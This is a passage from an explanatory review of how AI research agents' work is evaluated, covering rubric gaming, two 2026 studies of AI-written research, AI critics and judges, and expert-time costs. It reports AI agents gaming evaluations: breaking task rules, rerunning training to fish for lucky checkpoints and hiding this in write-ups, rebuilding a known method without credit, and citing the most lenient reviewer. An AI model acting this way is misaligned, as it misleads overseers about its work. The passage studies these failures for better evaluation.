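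A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without improving the substance of its work. If a report earns a point for discussing its limitations, a model can get that point with a stock paragraph that would fit any report. A more demanding item would require the report to identify the flaw most likely to change its conclusion, but then the grader needs to know what that flaw is. Training on the rubric makes the problem worse because it rewards the model for whatever graders accept as meeting each item. Keeping some items out of training would help show whether the work had improved.

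### AI agents that write research papers

Research is hard to judge by any of these methods, because a paper can contain working code, real data and correct statistics but still answer the wrong question. In two studies from 2026, experts examined such work closely.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new method for training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips but no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

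On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from going outside the task's rules. After adjusting for both, the researchers put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, as testing many versions of a model does on a leaderboard. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. Both also described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

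A reviewer who read only the write-ups could easily have missed this. The researchers found it by reading the models' records of their work and comparing scores after similar training times. An evaluator could also rerun the winning method several times with new random settings and report the average, which would remove most of the benefit of picking a lucky run.

GPT-6 Astra came out later, and its training data probably included the human method. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but its write-up did not mention the original. Evaluators who measured only performance would have credited the model with an invention.

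Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different check. They took the research questions of two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. Authors of the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission:

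| Criterion | Paper on AI personas | Paper on detecting changes in data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But they abandoned the most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. After trying a few ways of using a model's internal signals without success, one agent concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

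Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to hide or misrepresent results. The agents tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The agents' papers also weren't well written, so reviewers did not have to look past polished prose to find the problems.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Blind peer review would have avoided this problem but might have been less thorough. Kirgis and colleagues also cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better. However, a second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failings.

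### AI critics and AI judges

Close expert review takes a lot of time, so developers also use AI to find errors. An AI critic lists possible faults for a person to check, while an AI judge gives the verdict itself.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested AI critics at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. A critic can therefore help a rater who has the skill to confirm an error but not the time to find it. A rater who can't confirm the error has to trust the critic and may be persuaded by a false alarm.

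The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the AI reviewers listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. When a review questioned the basis of a paper, the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

One of the outside AI reviewers was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. An author who can choose among several AI reviewers can always cite the most lenient one, so the evaluator should choose the reviewer in advance.

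The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the human experts agreed with it. This agreement does not show that the reviewer could recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have agreed with the experts. A proper test would include papers that experts had accepted. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) has a similar gap. AI reviewers rated its five AI-written papers borderline or better for a workshop, but nobody compared the reviewers' standards with human decisions.

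Patwardhan and colleagues compared their AI judge with people. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. But the judge was a version of GPT-5, and it was less reliable on work by OpenAI's more capable models. The researchers connect this with evidence that models often favour their own answers, and still recommend human experts as the main graders.

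Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used an AI judge in place of experts on GDPval tasks and gave it each task's rubric and source material. As a check, the researchers compared the verdicts of three models from different companies, which agreed 72 to 77% of the time. The style biases of reward models and AI judges suggest that all three might prefer the better-formatted document. If they do, their agreement would not be evidence that the document is more accurate.

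### Spending expert time well

Checking can take up most of the time that AI saves. For the GDPval tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 took only about 4.5 minutes, and its work beat the human's 39% of the time. If a professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever it isn't good enough, the expected time is

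4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professional, but this way of working is only 1.12 times faster. A model with the same speed would save no time unless its work was good enough at least 28% of the time. Skipping the review would save far more time, but the professional would be relying on how the work looks. The calculation leaves out the damage from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

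Expert evaluation on this scale is also expensive for developers. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, and a comparison took more than an hour. For 220 tasks, that is roughly 2,000 hours of expert work per model.

An evaluator with less time can let an AI judge grade everything and have experts check a random sample. If experts examine 100 of 10,000 verdicts and find 20 wrong, the judge's true error rate is probably between about 12% and 28%. The experts can also record whether the errors favour longer or better-formatted work. The sample should not be limited to low-confidence verdicts, because the judge may have approved a polished mistake with high confidence.
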